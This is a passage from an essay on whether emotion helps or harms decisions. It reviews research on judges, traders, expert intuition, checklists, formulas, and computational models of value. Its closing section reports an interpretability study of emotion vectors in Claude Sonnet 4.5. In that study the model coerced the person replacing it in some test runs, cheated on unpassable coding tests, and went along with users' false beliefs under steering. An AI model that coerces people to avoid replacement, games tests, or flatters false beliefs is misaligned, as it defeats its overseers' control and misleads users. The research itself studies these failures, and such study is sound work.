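| Does a doctor's note obtained after an arrest protect a marijuana user from prosecution? (134 judges) | Man of 55 dying of bone cancer: 84% yes | Unemployed man of 19 with mild seizures: 54% yes |
| Should a bankrupt person's credit card debt be cancelled? (198 judges) | Ran it up caring for a sick mother: 52% yes | Ran it up on a beach holiday: 32% yes |

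Experience did little to protect judges from the influence of emotion. New and long-serving judges reacted to the Peruvian man's story to about the same extent, and the bankruptcy judges were affected even though they had handled similar cases hundreds of times. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana users almost alike, but New York judges with the same specialty were the most affected of all.

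In most of these cases the judges should have ignored the party's character, but it does not follow that liking or disliking him caused the difference. A judge might calmly decide that a hired killer is dangerous and look for a legal reason to keep him in prison, which would be bad legal reasoning but need not involve any feeling. The effects were also limited. Wistrich and colleagues note that most judges in the passport case would have ruled the same way on both men.

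### The ideal of the dispassionate judge

American judges usually say that feelings have no place in their decisions. At her Senate confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan was asked whether a judge should ever rely on feelings in a very close case, and she replied that "it's law all the way down". A good argument for this ideal is that nobody can know in advance what the law requires if judges apply one rule to people they like and another to people they dislike.

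The legal scholar Terry Maroney (2015), in *Why Choose?*, accepts that judges should watch for such favouritism, but thinks Wistrich and colleagues were wrong to describe their experiments as a contest between heart and head, because they tested quick liking and disliking, which is a small part of emotion. She asks us to imagine a judge sentencing a drug addict who sincerely wants to recover. His children will go into foster care if he goes to prison, but an elderly widow lost her home through his fraud. The judge may feel pity for the children and anger on behalf of the widow, and each feeling is based on a fact that matters to the sentence. Maroney argues that people can feel slowly as well as quickly, and that a judge can examine a feeling and still keep it.

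She also argues that expecting judges to have no emotions makes their work harder. Judges who must appear to feel nothing are likely to suppress what they feel, and a judge who won't admit to disliking a defendant can't ask whether the dislike has affected a ruling. Experiments by Jane Richards and James Gross, published in 2000, support part of her argument. People who hid their feelings while looking at upsetting slides remembered less of what they were told about the slides, which would be a serious problem for a judge hearing testimony. People who reinterpreted the slides in a more detached way did not have this memory loss.

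Those experiments did not involve judges, and I would not expect admitting to anger to be enough to make a judge fair. But Maroney's argument does not depend on that. The authority claim can mean either that judges should have no feelings or that they should check their feelings against the law, and they can only check feelings they know they have.

### Traders' bodies

Traders have no duty to be dispassionate, and their profits are a record of how well they decide. For "The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing" (2002), Andrew Lo and Dmitry Repin attached sensors to ten professional traders at work. The traders' skin conductance rose during sudden market events, and measures of their heart and circulation changed when prices became more volatile. These reactions seemed to vary with experience. The study could not show whether the reactions improved the traders' decisions,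 harmed them or merely accompanied them.

In 2005 Lo, Repin and Brett Steenbarger surveyed 80 people taking an online course in day trading. Those who reacted more intensely to gains and losses traded worse. This seems to support staying calm, although losing money may also have caused some of the stronger reactions.

In "Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor" (2016), Narayanan Kandasamy, John Coates and colleagues asked 18 male traders at a hedge fund to count their own heartbeats without touching their pulse. The traders were more accurate than 48 people who did not trade, and the more accurate traders had made more money and lasted longer in the job. The finding is consistent with Damasio's idea of somatic markers, since a trader who senses his body well could presumably make better use of its warnings.

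The evidence is thin, however. With 18 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.05 to 0.8. Traders with poor counts may have lost their jobs, or years of trading may have sharpened the skill, and measurements taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear what the heartbeat-counting test measures. A person can score well by knowing roughly how fast their heart beats and estimating how much time has passed, and traders may be good at estimating. When Olivier Desmedt and colleagues (2018) told people to count only the beats they actually felt, scores fell sharply. Nobody showed that the traders used their heartbeats when making decisions.

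The two findings are compatible in any case. A trader can sense his body accurately without reacting strongly to every loss.

### When experts can trust a hunch

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to settle a disagreement about experts. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they agreed that a hunch deserves trust if it meets two conditions:

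- The environment is regular enough that the same signs usually lead to the same results.
- The person has had long practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback on whether each judgement was right.

Klein's best-known case is a fire commander whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not die down as it should have, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He could not explain at the time how he had known.

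His unease meets both conditions. Heat, noise and the effect of water are related in much the same way from fire to fire, and a commander sees within minutes whether he has judged them correctly. If he fights 50 fires a year for 15 years, he has 750 chances to learn. The story is a weak test of his accuracy, since people remember getting out just before a floor collapsed better than getting out for nothing. But it shows how a feeling could reflect knowledge that a person cannot put into words.

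An analyst who predicts whether a government will still be in power in ten years must wait a decade to learn whether she was right, so she might get only three such lessons in her career. If she was wrong, she can say that she misjudged only the timing. No two countries are alike, and the conditions that kept the last government in power may no longer exist. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts, who as a group did little better than chance and worse than simple formulas.

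The commander did better than the analyst, which is the opposite of what we would expect if emotion were the problem. He acted on a feeling, while she may have worked through her evidence calmly for weeks. The two conditions predict this result because they concern what a person has had the chance to learn, which does not depend on whether the judgement is emotional.

Differences in practice and feedback also help explain the findings on the other professionals. The London traders held their positions for hours at most, often only for minutes or seconds, so they had thousands of quick results to learn from. The day-trading students had far less practice, so their strong reactions were less informative. It is debatable whether even short-term markets are regular enough to reward hunches, because traders who spot a pattern tend to erase it by trading on it. Parole judges have long practice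 but poor feedback, which helps explain why decades on the bench do not make their impressions reliable. In Meier's data, prisoners who returned to prison took four years on average to do so, and a judge never learns what would have happened under the opposite decision.

The conditions explain less about the football results. A lost game has no bearing on what a teenage burglar deserves, so a feeling it causes should not affect the sentence. But an irritable judge may not know that the game is the reason. He also cannot rely on how sure he feels, since Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

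Feedback can also mislead when a decision helps cause the result that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor, described by the physician Lewis Thomas, who was known for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Parole judges may have a similar problem. Meier and colleagues used the effect of a prisoner's place in the queue to estimate the effect of parole itself, and found that early release made people less likely to return to prison. A judge who refuses parole and later hears that the man is back in prison may conclude that his instinct was right, when the refusal was part of the cause.

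## Trials of rules and training that guard against misleading instincts

A judge can't correct for an influence she hasn't noticed, and people can feel sure of a wrong hunch, so institutions seldom rely on willpower alone. They use remedies that each suit a different kind of error, such as waiting periods, advance training, checklists, and formulas that make part of the decision.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | What happens to the person's feelings |
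|---|---|---|
| A strong feeling will pass, but the act is hard to undo | Delay | The person can act on whatever feeling is left after the wait |
| A response learned in one setting misfires in another | Training | The person keeps the feeling and checks whether it fits the situation |
| People under pressure skip steps they know | Fixed procedure | The steps are the same whatever anyone feels |
| People get too little feedback to learn which hunches are right | Formula or structured scoring | A formula leaves feelings out, and structured scoring postpones them |

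### Making people wait

Someone who sets out in a rage to buy a gun may have calmed down a week later. In January 2024, six American states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all gun buyers, and other states had narrower rules, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 percent. They used every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014, comparing the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. States that choose such laws may differ from others in ways that also affect violence, so they also examined the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a wait between 1994 and 1998. The estimate was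 again 17 percent. Homicides by other means did not rise, so would-be shooters apparently did not switch to other weapons.

A later study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), contradicts this. It analysed state death rates up to 2019 and estimated that gun homicides after a waiting-period law were 0.99 times what they would otherwise have been, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.14. A 17 percent fall would be 0.83, which is outside that range.

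Luca and colleagues compared average death rates before and after each law, so they could have credited the law with the effects of other changes over those decades, such as in policing or the drug trade. Schell and colleagues followed year-to-year changes over the first five years of each law and adjusted for gun ownership, imprisonment and violent crime. But they also assumed from the start that a single law was unlikely to change gun deaths by more than about 20 percent, which pulls their estimate towards no effect. The effect on homicide is therefore doubtful, and 17 percent is probably too high.

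The evidence on suicide is mixed too. Luca and colleagues found 7 to 11 percent fewer gun suicides, but the result did not hold when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Schell and colleagues found a fall of about 2 percent that could easily be due to chance. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, studied Wisconsin, which repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in 2015. Handgun suicides then rose to about 30 percent above the level estimated for Wisconsin without the repeal. This result comes from one state, where the rate was already rising, and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

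Making people wait to get a gun could save lives even if their despair doesn't subside. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that about 90 percent of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 53 percent of attempts by hanging. A person who cannot get a gun and uses another method is much more likely to survive. So even a clear fall in suicides would not prove that the wait worked by giving despair time to subside.

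Consumer law uses the same idea. Many American laws give people three days to cancel a purchase made at home, because buyers may find it hard to make a salesman leave and may feel obliged to him as a guest. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed sellers and found that customers hardly ever cancel. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53 percent said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) adds that only five sellers reported losing more than a tenth of their customers to cancellation.

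One reason may be that a gun buyer has to wait, while a customer has to change her mind, remember her right and act on it within three days. Many customers also discover what is wrong with a purchase only later, and a pause does not help someone who is missing information. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggests, more hopefully, that sellers may offer better deals because customers could back out. The survey cannot rule this out. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that customers rarely use the right when a sale takes a long time to complete, perhaps because they have already had time to think.

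### Training people to reread a situation

In one exercise, a group leader in Chicago puts teenage boys in pairs and gives one of them a ball, which the other has 30 seconds to get. Almost all of them try to force their partner's fist open. Afterwards the leader points out that nobody asked for the ball. The boys say their partner would have refused or thought them weak, but the partners usually say they would have handed it over, since it was only a ball.

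The exercise comes from Becoming a Man, a programme of weekly group sessions during the school day. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) describes two trials in poor neighbourhoods, with 2,740 boys in 2009–10 and 2,064 in 2013–15. Among boys who took part, arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50 percent while the programme was running. Only about half the boys offered a place attended, so the reduction per boy offered a place was about half as large. In the earlier trial the effect on arrests did not last after the sessions ended, but graduation rates rose by 12 to 19 percent.

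The researchers think the boys had learned a response that protected them on the street and were using it where it did harm. If a teacher shouts at a boy to stop talking, he may react as if someone were challenging him in front of his friends. The programme doesn't teach boys that fighting is always wrong, since backing down can be dangerous where they live. Its staff say some boys have the opposite problem and need to stand up for themselves more. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man* describes another exercise, which is to ask "What would a camera see?" A camera would record a stranger scowling, but not that he was scowling at you.

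To test this explanation, the researchers had some of the boys play a game for real money. A boy received $10 and heard over a walkie-talkie that his partner was taking $6 of it. He could then take money from the partner, who did not exist. Boys who had been through the programme spent about 80 percent longer deciding, but they took as much as the others. If the programme had made them gentler or more obedient, they should have taken less.

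The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) reports that the gap in decision time between boys with and without the training shrank by more than half when the researchers made everyone wait 30 seconds before deciding, which fits the idea that the trained boys had learned to pause. But the programme added only about one second to the 1.1 seconds that the typical untrained boy took, and thinking for an extra second about $6 is very different from walking away from a fight. The programme also made no detectable difference to how often boys said in a survey that they acted automatically.

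Later results at larger scale were weaker. The same report covers four trials with 9,804 students. The results look consistently good in the 2009–10 and 2013–15 trials and mixed in another, while in the remaining one the programme seemed to do nothing or some harm. Across all four, violent-crime arrests among participants fell by between 19 and 37 percent, depending on when the researchers measured them, and only the 37 percent fall was statistically significant. The schools with the worst results may have been better organised and in safer areas. Boys there may have had less need of a street reflex and so less to unlearn, which would fit the theory, but the researchers found no data that confirmed this or any other explanation.

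A related programme, Choose to Change, reached teenagers, many of whom had stopped going to school. It combined group sessions with a mentor who spent about eight hours a week with each teenager and helped them practise what the sessions taught. *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention* (Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,074 young people, half of whom were offered a place. Over two years, the offer reduced the chance of an arrest for a violent crime by 23 percent. After four years, those offered a place were 12 percent less likely to have been arrested for anything. The total number of arrests did not clearly fall, so the programme may have kept some people from being arrested at all without changing those who were arrested repeatedly. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the thinking exercises and how much from having a reliable adult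 around.

Police officers often have to decide in seconds whether someone is dangerous. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) describes a trial with 2,070 Chicago officers. Half received four sessions on noticing their own bodily reactions and considering other explanations for what they saw, such as that a driver who jumps out of his car may need help. Trained officers used non-lethal force 29 times a month per 1,000 officers, compared with 38 in the comparison group. That difference was marginally significant, but arrests for minor matters such as disorderly conduct also fell by 23 percent, and trained officers took about half as many days off for injuries. The effects faded within a year.

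In a simulator, the trained officers were more likely to shoot when someone posed a direct threat, but did not shoot more often overall. So the training did more than calm them. It made their response match the danger more closely, which is what philosophers mean when they say that fear fits its object.

Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015) object in *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* that policies based on behavioural science often assume a separation between emotion and cognition that neuroscience does not support. The Crime Lab explains its programme in terms of System 1 and System 2, but the trials counted arrests, and those results don't depend on that explanation. The ball exercise illustrates the Stoic view equally well, because a boy who stops judging that he is being challenged has less reason to be angry, and so less anger to overrule.

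### Checklists

A surgical team may know that a patient needs antibiotics before the first cut and still forget to give them when rushed. More knowledge would not help, and neither would a calmer temperament if the team is just busy.

Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the antibiotics and the number of sponges. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and serious complications from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements over the same months could explain part of the change.

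David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had required hospitals to report whether they used such checklists. The 30-day death rate was 0.71 percent in the three months before a hospital adopted the checklist and 0.65 percent in the three months after. With more than 200,000 operations, the study would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths.

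Ontario's death rate was already low, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. Critics also suspected that many teams ticked the boxes without stopping to talk. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) had more control over the checklist's introduction, choosing at random the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted it. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, though the drop in deaths could have been chance. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but a rule requiring it doesn't guarantee that they will.

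Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested whether checklists help surgical teams under pressure. In a simulated operating room, 17 teams handled a total of 106 emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Teams missed 6 percent of the essential steps when they had a checklist for the crisis and 23 percent when they did not. Because the emergencies were simulated, the trial does not show whether checklists help more patients survive.

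A checklist can leave room for feeling. The surgical checklist gives the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses a moment to raise concerns before the operation starts. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient might otherwise say nothing.

### Formulas and structured scores

Statistical formulas can help where feedback is too poor for hunches to improve, as in parole and often in hiring, because researchers can build them from thousands of past cases. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared formulas with experts at predicting outcomes such as illness, school grades and criminal behaviour. Formulas were clearly better in nearly half the studies, clearly worse in eight, and about as good in the rest. On average they were about 10 percent more accurate.

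Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that when a formula combined the evidence about job applicants, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance. When experts combined such evidence in their heads, the correlation was 0.28. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in performance, but that is more than twice the experts' 8 percent.

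One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer to the same facts, whether it is used before lunch, after lunch or after a football upset. People are inconsistent even when they are calm, because they forget a fact or weigh it differently the next day. The studies therefore support taking some decisions away from unaided judgement, whether or not that judgement is emotional.

Formulas fail when they leave out something important. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would give a high probability that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction.

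Structured scoring lets people include such facts while limiting first impressions. In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for assigning recruits. Interviewers had to ask factual questions about six traits and score each one before moving to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. That intuitive score predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six trait scores. Kahneman concluded that intuition can be useful after people have collected the facts separately. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues also supports structure, finding a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

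AI can provide the structure for job interviews while people make the hiring decisions. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants and a person interviewed the others, but human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more offers and were 17 percent more likely to have started the job and still be in it after a month. The recruiters apparently learned more from the AI's interviews.

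Giving people a score does not always help. In a Wisconsin trial, a judge saw a risk score before setting bail in some cases, chosen at random. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) found that the score did not detectably improve the judge's decisions, and that following the score alone would have given worse results. The score was a simple points system, so the trial is weak evidence of how judges would do with the AI models of 2026.

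Another system uses nurses' worry as data. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient check on him more often and write more notes, sometimes before his measurements look alarming. In a trial covering about 60,000 hospital stays, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested a program that detects these patterns and alerts the whole team. Patients on wards with the program had a 36 percent lower risk of dying at any given time. More of them went to intensive care, as one would expect if staff were acting on the alerts. The program made better use of nurses' concern than people had, because that concern no longer depended on a nurse speaking up or a doctor listening.

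### A parole panel

Suppose a panel must decide whether to release a man who has served six years for robbery. Several things could go wrong, and each needs its own remedy.

A parole board member may still be upset by the previous case. If she notices, she could ask for a delay, but the prisoner would have to wait in prison. Regular breaks would help even if she didn't notice. Drawing the order of cases by lot would also stop prisoners without lawyers from always coming last. A prisoner's place in the queue would still have an effect, but places would be assigned at random.

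The man may stare at the table and give short answers, which some members take as a lack of remorse. The camera question is useful here because a camera would show only a man looking down, which could equally mean that he is frightened or has learned in prison to say little. Training could make members consider these other explanations, but it could not tell them which is true, and its effects might fade as they did among the Chicago police.

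The members would use a short checklist to confirm that they have all read the prison's report, that the man has seen it, and that somebody has asked where he will live. Each member would then score his conduct, his plans and his support at home separately and in private, before anyone gives an overall view. Otherwise the members may follow whoever speaks first.

A formula could estimate a prisoner's risk of committing another crime consistently, but faults in its data would distort its estimates. If police arrest people in some neighbourhoods more often for the same conduct, the formula will overstate the risk for people who live there. The data also don't show how prisoners the panel refused to release would have behaved if freed.

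The panel must also decide when to overrule the formula. Suppose the formula only says "release" or "refuse", and is right in 70 cases out of 100. The panel reverses it in 20 cases. If 12 of those were correct and 8 were mistakes, the panel ends up right in only

70 − 12 + 8 = 66 cases

If the numbers were reversed, it would be right in 74. Overruling the formula therefore helps only if the panel picks cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) found that this is difficult in hiring. Across 15 firms that used a job test, managers who more often hired against its recommendations hired workers who left sooner.

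That is a good reason to make overruling rare, but not to forbid it. Suppose the man sent his former wife a threatening letter last week. A formula based on his age and past convictions would leave the letter out, and the panel's alarm would be as good a reason to overrule it as a broken leg is to doubt a prediction that someone will go to the cinema. The panel should have to write down the fact that alarmed them, since they have time to look for it. A strict demand for reasons can be dangerous when there is less time, as there often is for a fire crew. A fire commander who had to explain his unease before ordering his crew out might have been too late.

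Sympathy can also help people notice something a rule leaves out, in cases that involve more than prediction. In 2004 a federal judge in Utah, Paul Cassell, had to sentence Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old who had sold marijuana three times and carried a gun at some of the sales. The law required at least 55 years. Cassell called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational", and pointed out that the law was more lenient towards some murderers, but he imposed it. Angelos left prison in 2016.

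The rule prevented a judge from favouring a defendant he felt sorry for, as it was meant to. But Cassell's sympathy rested on a comparison that anyone could check. If the rule had let him depart from the minimum by giving written reasons that a higher court could review, he could have acted on that sympathy, and the rule would still have guarded against favouritism.

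## Computational models and artificial agents

Someone who builds a decision-maker from scratch can explore whether reason needs emotion by asking what the agent would lack without it. Researchers have identified several tasks that any agent with limited time must somehow perform, and that emotion seems to perform in people.

### Interrupting oneself

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs did not think as people do. He wrote that human thinking is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once, and that programs lacked both features. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon replied by working out how a program could meet both objections.

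Simon assumed that the brain does only a few things at a time. Such a creature can still pursue many goals in turn if it has some way to stop pursuing each one. It can stop when it reaches the goal, when the result is good enough, when time runs out (which Simon called impatience) or when all its methods have failed (discouragement). Taking turns works as long as the creature notices each need early enough. Someone who gets hungry long before she is in danger of starving can finish writing a letter before she eats, but if a car swerves towards her, she has to react immediately.

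Simon argued that the creature needs an interrupt system to survive such events. Part of it must keep watch while the rest gets on with the current task, and must be able to interrupt that task. Simon identified emotion with this mechanism, which can be triggered by sudden events, bodily needs or anxious memories. The interruption often leads to an organised response, as when a trained soldier hears an approaching aircraft. In his account, emotion becomes disruptive when repeated interruptions break up that response as well.

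Simon also explained why practice calms people down. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road, while an experienced one can talk and watch the road at the same time. But people also learn to be alarmed by new things, which is how a fire commander could come to feel uneasy about a room that was too quiet.

On Simon's account, emotions interrupt plans, including sensible ones, when something more urgent comes up. If he was right, an emotion can oppose what a person is doing without opposing what she has reason to do. This counts against treating every inner struggle as a conflict between reason and emotion. Emotion must involve more than interruption, however, since a ringing phone can interrupt a film but has no emotions. Simon himself doubted that his theory covered the emotion people feel when they listen to music. Later theorists, including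 Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), kept his idea that emotions arise from interruptions and conflicts among goals.

### Stored and planned values

An agent that has dropped its current task must choose another, so it needs some measure of what its options are worth. It can use a cached value, stored from past outcomes, or a planned value, calculated when needed from a model of what each action will lead to. Computer scientists call the first kind of learning model-free and the second model-based.

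Suppose a woman can drive to work over a bridge or by the ring road. Her past trips have given the bridge a stored value of 10 and the ring road a stored value of 6. Then a flood closes the bridge, and a trip that way is worth 0. If she relies on stored values, each trip moves the value a tenth of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value)

The value she gives the bridge falls to 9, then 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9. After four wasted trips it is still higher than the value of the ring road, so she makes a fifth before she switches. If she plans instead, she only needs to hear on the radio that the bridge has closed. She works out that the trip would get her nowhere and takes the ring road that morning.

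The 0.1 in the formula is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.5, the stored value would drop to 5 after one bad trip, but then a single traffic jam would also put her off the better route. Once she has switched routes, she learns nothing more about the bridge, so its stored value stays at 5.9 even after it reopens. Some fears may last for the same reason. A man who avoids dogs after a bite never has the harmless encounters that would correct his fear.

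Planning can require a lot of computation. A journey with 20 junctions and two ways to turn at each has more than a million possible routes (2²⁰), while a driver with stored values compares only two numbers at each junction. Fiery Cushman (2013) points out in *Action, Outcome, and Value* that people can reason their way to the best of a few mortgages, which differ in a handful of numbers, but not to the best house, because houses differ in too many ways.

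Stored values can guide a long journey because an agent can treat reaching a promising place as a reward in itself. On a commute, the last turn gains value because it leads to work, the turn before it because it leads to the last one, and so on back to the front door. Cushman writes that such an agent knows that a move "feels good, but it has no idea why". Recordings from monkeys fit this account. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain at first fired when the animals got juice, but once a visual cue reliably predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead.

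Rats seem to use both stored values and planning. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in the food, then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, as it would if it relied on a stored value for pressing. Under others it stops, as it would if it were planning.

### Actions and outcomes instead of emotion and reason

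Cushman keeps two processes in moral judgement but resists calling the stored value emotion and the planned value reason. He argues that Greene's emotional process must handle information, since people's refusal to push the stranger off the footbridge depends on details such as whether the death is a means of saving the others. He argues that the supposedly cognitive process must also involve affect because, as Hume argued, a calculation does not motivate someone who does not care about the result. In Cushman's theory, one process attaches value to actions, such as hitting, and the other to expected outcomes, such as a broken nose.

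Cushman and others tested this by asking volunteers to do things that looked harmful but were not, such as firing a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. The volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing. They knew nobody would be hurt, so the act itself apparently bothered them. In another set of studies, people rated how upset they would be by acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Those who minded such acts more were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the tasks were two years apart. How much people minded seeing a footballer break his leg predicted their judgements weakly or not at all.

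Ayars (2016) agrees that Cushman's contrast concerns what people value, not whether they feel, but doubts that stored values explain moral judgement. People learn to dislike many actions, such as swallowing bitter medicine, without thinking them wrong. The theory also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will reach different moral verdicts, but there is little evidence that they do. Stored values could therefore explain much of the reluctance to push without explaining the belief that pushing is wrong.

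Molly Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) adds a third process, a reflex to approach likely rewards and hold back from likely harms. Crockett describes the brain as adding up the outputs of all three processes to reach a decision. The reflex can also cut planning short, because people tend to abandon a line of thought that leads to something awful.

This could explain why people judge killing as a means more harshly than killing as a side effect. Suppose that saving five people is worth 5 and killing one is worth −1. When someone turns a trolley onto a side track, the rescue and the death are separate results, so a person who cannot bear to think about the death still counts the 5. When someone drops a man through a trapdoor to stop the trolley, the rescue happens only because of the death, so a person who stops thinking at the death never considers the rescue and counts 0. The hypothesis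 does not show whether people are right to draw this distinction.

Planning and stored values also shape each other. The driver who hears about the bridge could imagine five wasted trips, and the stored value would fall to 5.9 before she started the car. Crockett suggests that people can retrain their moral reactions in this way, and Cushman cites evidence that advice and regret about options they didn't choose also change stored values. Stored values, in turn, help determine which thoughts people hold in mind. A poker player keeps the rule "hide your feelings" in mind during the game and drops it afterwards, and Cushman reports evidence that habit learning controls this switch.

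None of this restores the old division between reason and emotion, because planning needs values too. The woman who plans her route switches only because she wants to get to work. If she were driving to see her sick son in hospital, the planned value might be full of emotion, while her habit of taking the bridge might involve almost no feeling. There may well be two kinds of valuation, but each can be emotional or calm. The authority claim then becomes a practical question. Planning deserves more trust when the model is accurate and the options are few, and stored values deserve more when the problem is large and resembles past ones.

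The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that even this picture makes affect look too rigid. In "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), he argued that affect is a flexible learning system. On his account, it registers how likely, how risky and how good outcomes are, and it helps people imagine what would happen if they acted differently. If he is right, affect is part of planning.

Railton takes one of his cases from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people condemned the pair but could not say what was wrong, and Haidt concluded that they had judged by gut feeling and used reasoning only to try to justify the verdict. Railton replied that the feeling may have been a response to the risk the siblings took, which their good luck does not excuse. People likewise blame a drunk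 driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

This is a good reply, but it shows only that the feeling could have been sensible. Greene answered in 2017 that affective learning is only as good as the examples and training it receives, the same doubt he had already raised about gut responses to unfamiliar problems. Railton can accept that, because reasoning from unrepresentative examples also goes wrong.

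### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar ideas to artificial intelligence in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He recalled reading about a man much like Elliot, who lost all emotion through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. He suggested that people's emotions act as "some kind of a value function thing" that evolution built in.

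A value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest form of trial-and-error training, an AI model may take thousands of steps and get one grade at the end, so it learns nothing until then. A value function could let it learn earlier, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks human emotions are useful so widely because they are simple, though he adds that hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly where food is plentiful.

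Comparing emotion to a value function explains part of what such a patient loses, since someone with no sense that an option is good enough has no reason to stop comparing options. But a value function normally produces a single number, and emotions that feel equally bad can have different effects. Fear makes people more cautious, while anger makes them bolder. Sutskever's own view of value functions also fits the case imperfectly. He said later in the interview that they make learning more efficient, but that a system can do anything without one, only more slowly. The patient had trouble with making decisions, not with learning, although someone who decides too slowly may be unable to get dressed in time for work.

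### Emotion concepts in Claude

Large language models learn to predict human-written text, and people's emotions affect what they say and do next. A model that tracks emotions should therefore predict better. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such tracking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, developed.

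The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral conversations. This gave a vector for each emotion, a list of numbers that describes a direction in the model's activity.

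The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous strengthened the "terrified" vector. The emotions differed from one another mainly in how pleasant and how intense they were, as they do in the world's languages. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising in a system that learned from human writing.

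They then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding a small amount of one to the model's activations or subtracting it. Adding the "blissful" vector to descriptions of activities made the model more likely to choose those activities, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely to choose them.

The same method changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had a chance to coerce the person responsible. An early version of the model coerced the person in 22 percent of runs. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and slightly strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In programming tests that no honest solution could pass, moving the "desperate" vector from strongly suppressed to strongly boosted raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70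 percent. In some cases of cheating, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of emotion.

Each emotion had its own effects, as in people, and reducing emotion in general would have made some behaviour worse. Weakening the "nervous" vector made coercion more common and left the model with fewer moral reservations in its reasoning. Boosting either "happy" or "sad" made coercion rarer. Boosting "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with users' false beliefs, while weakening them made it needlessly harsh.

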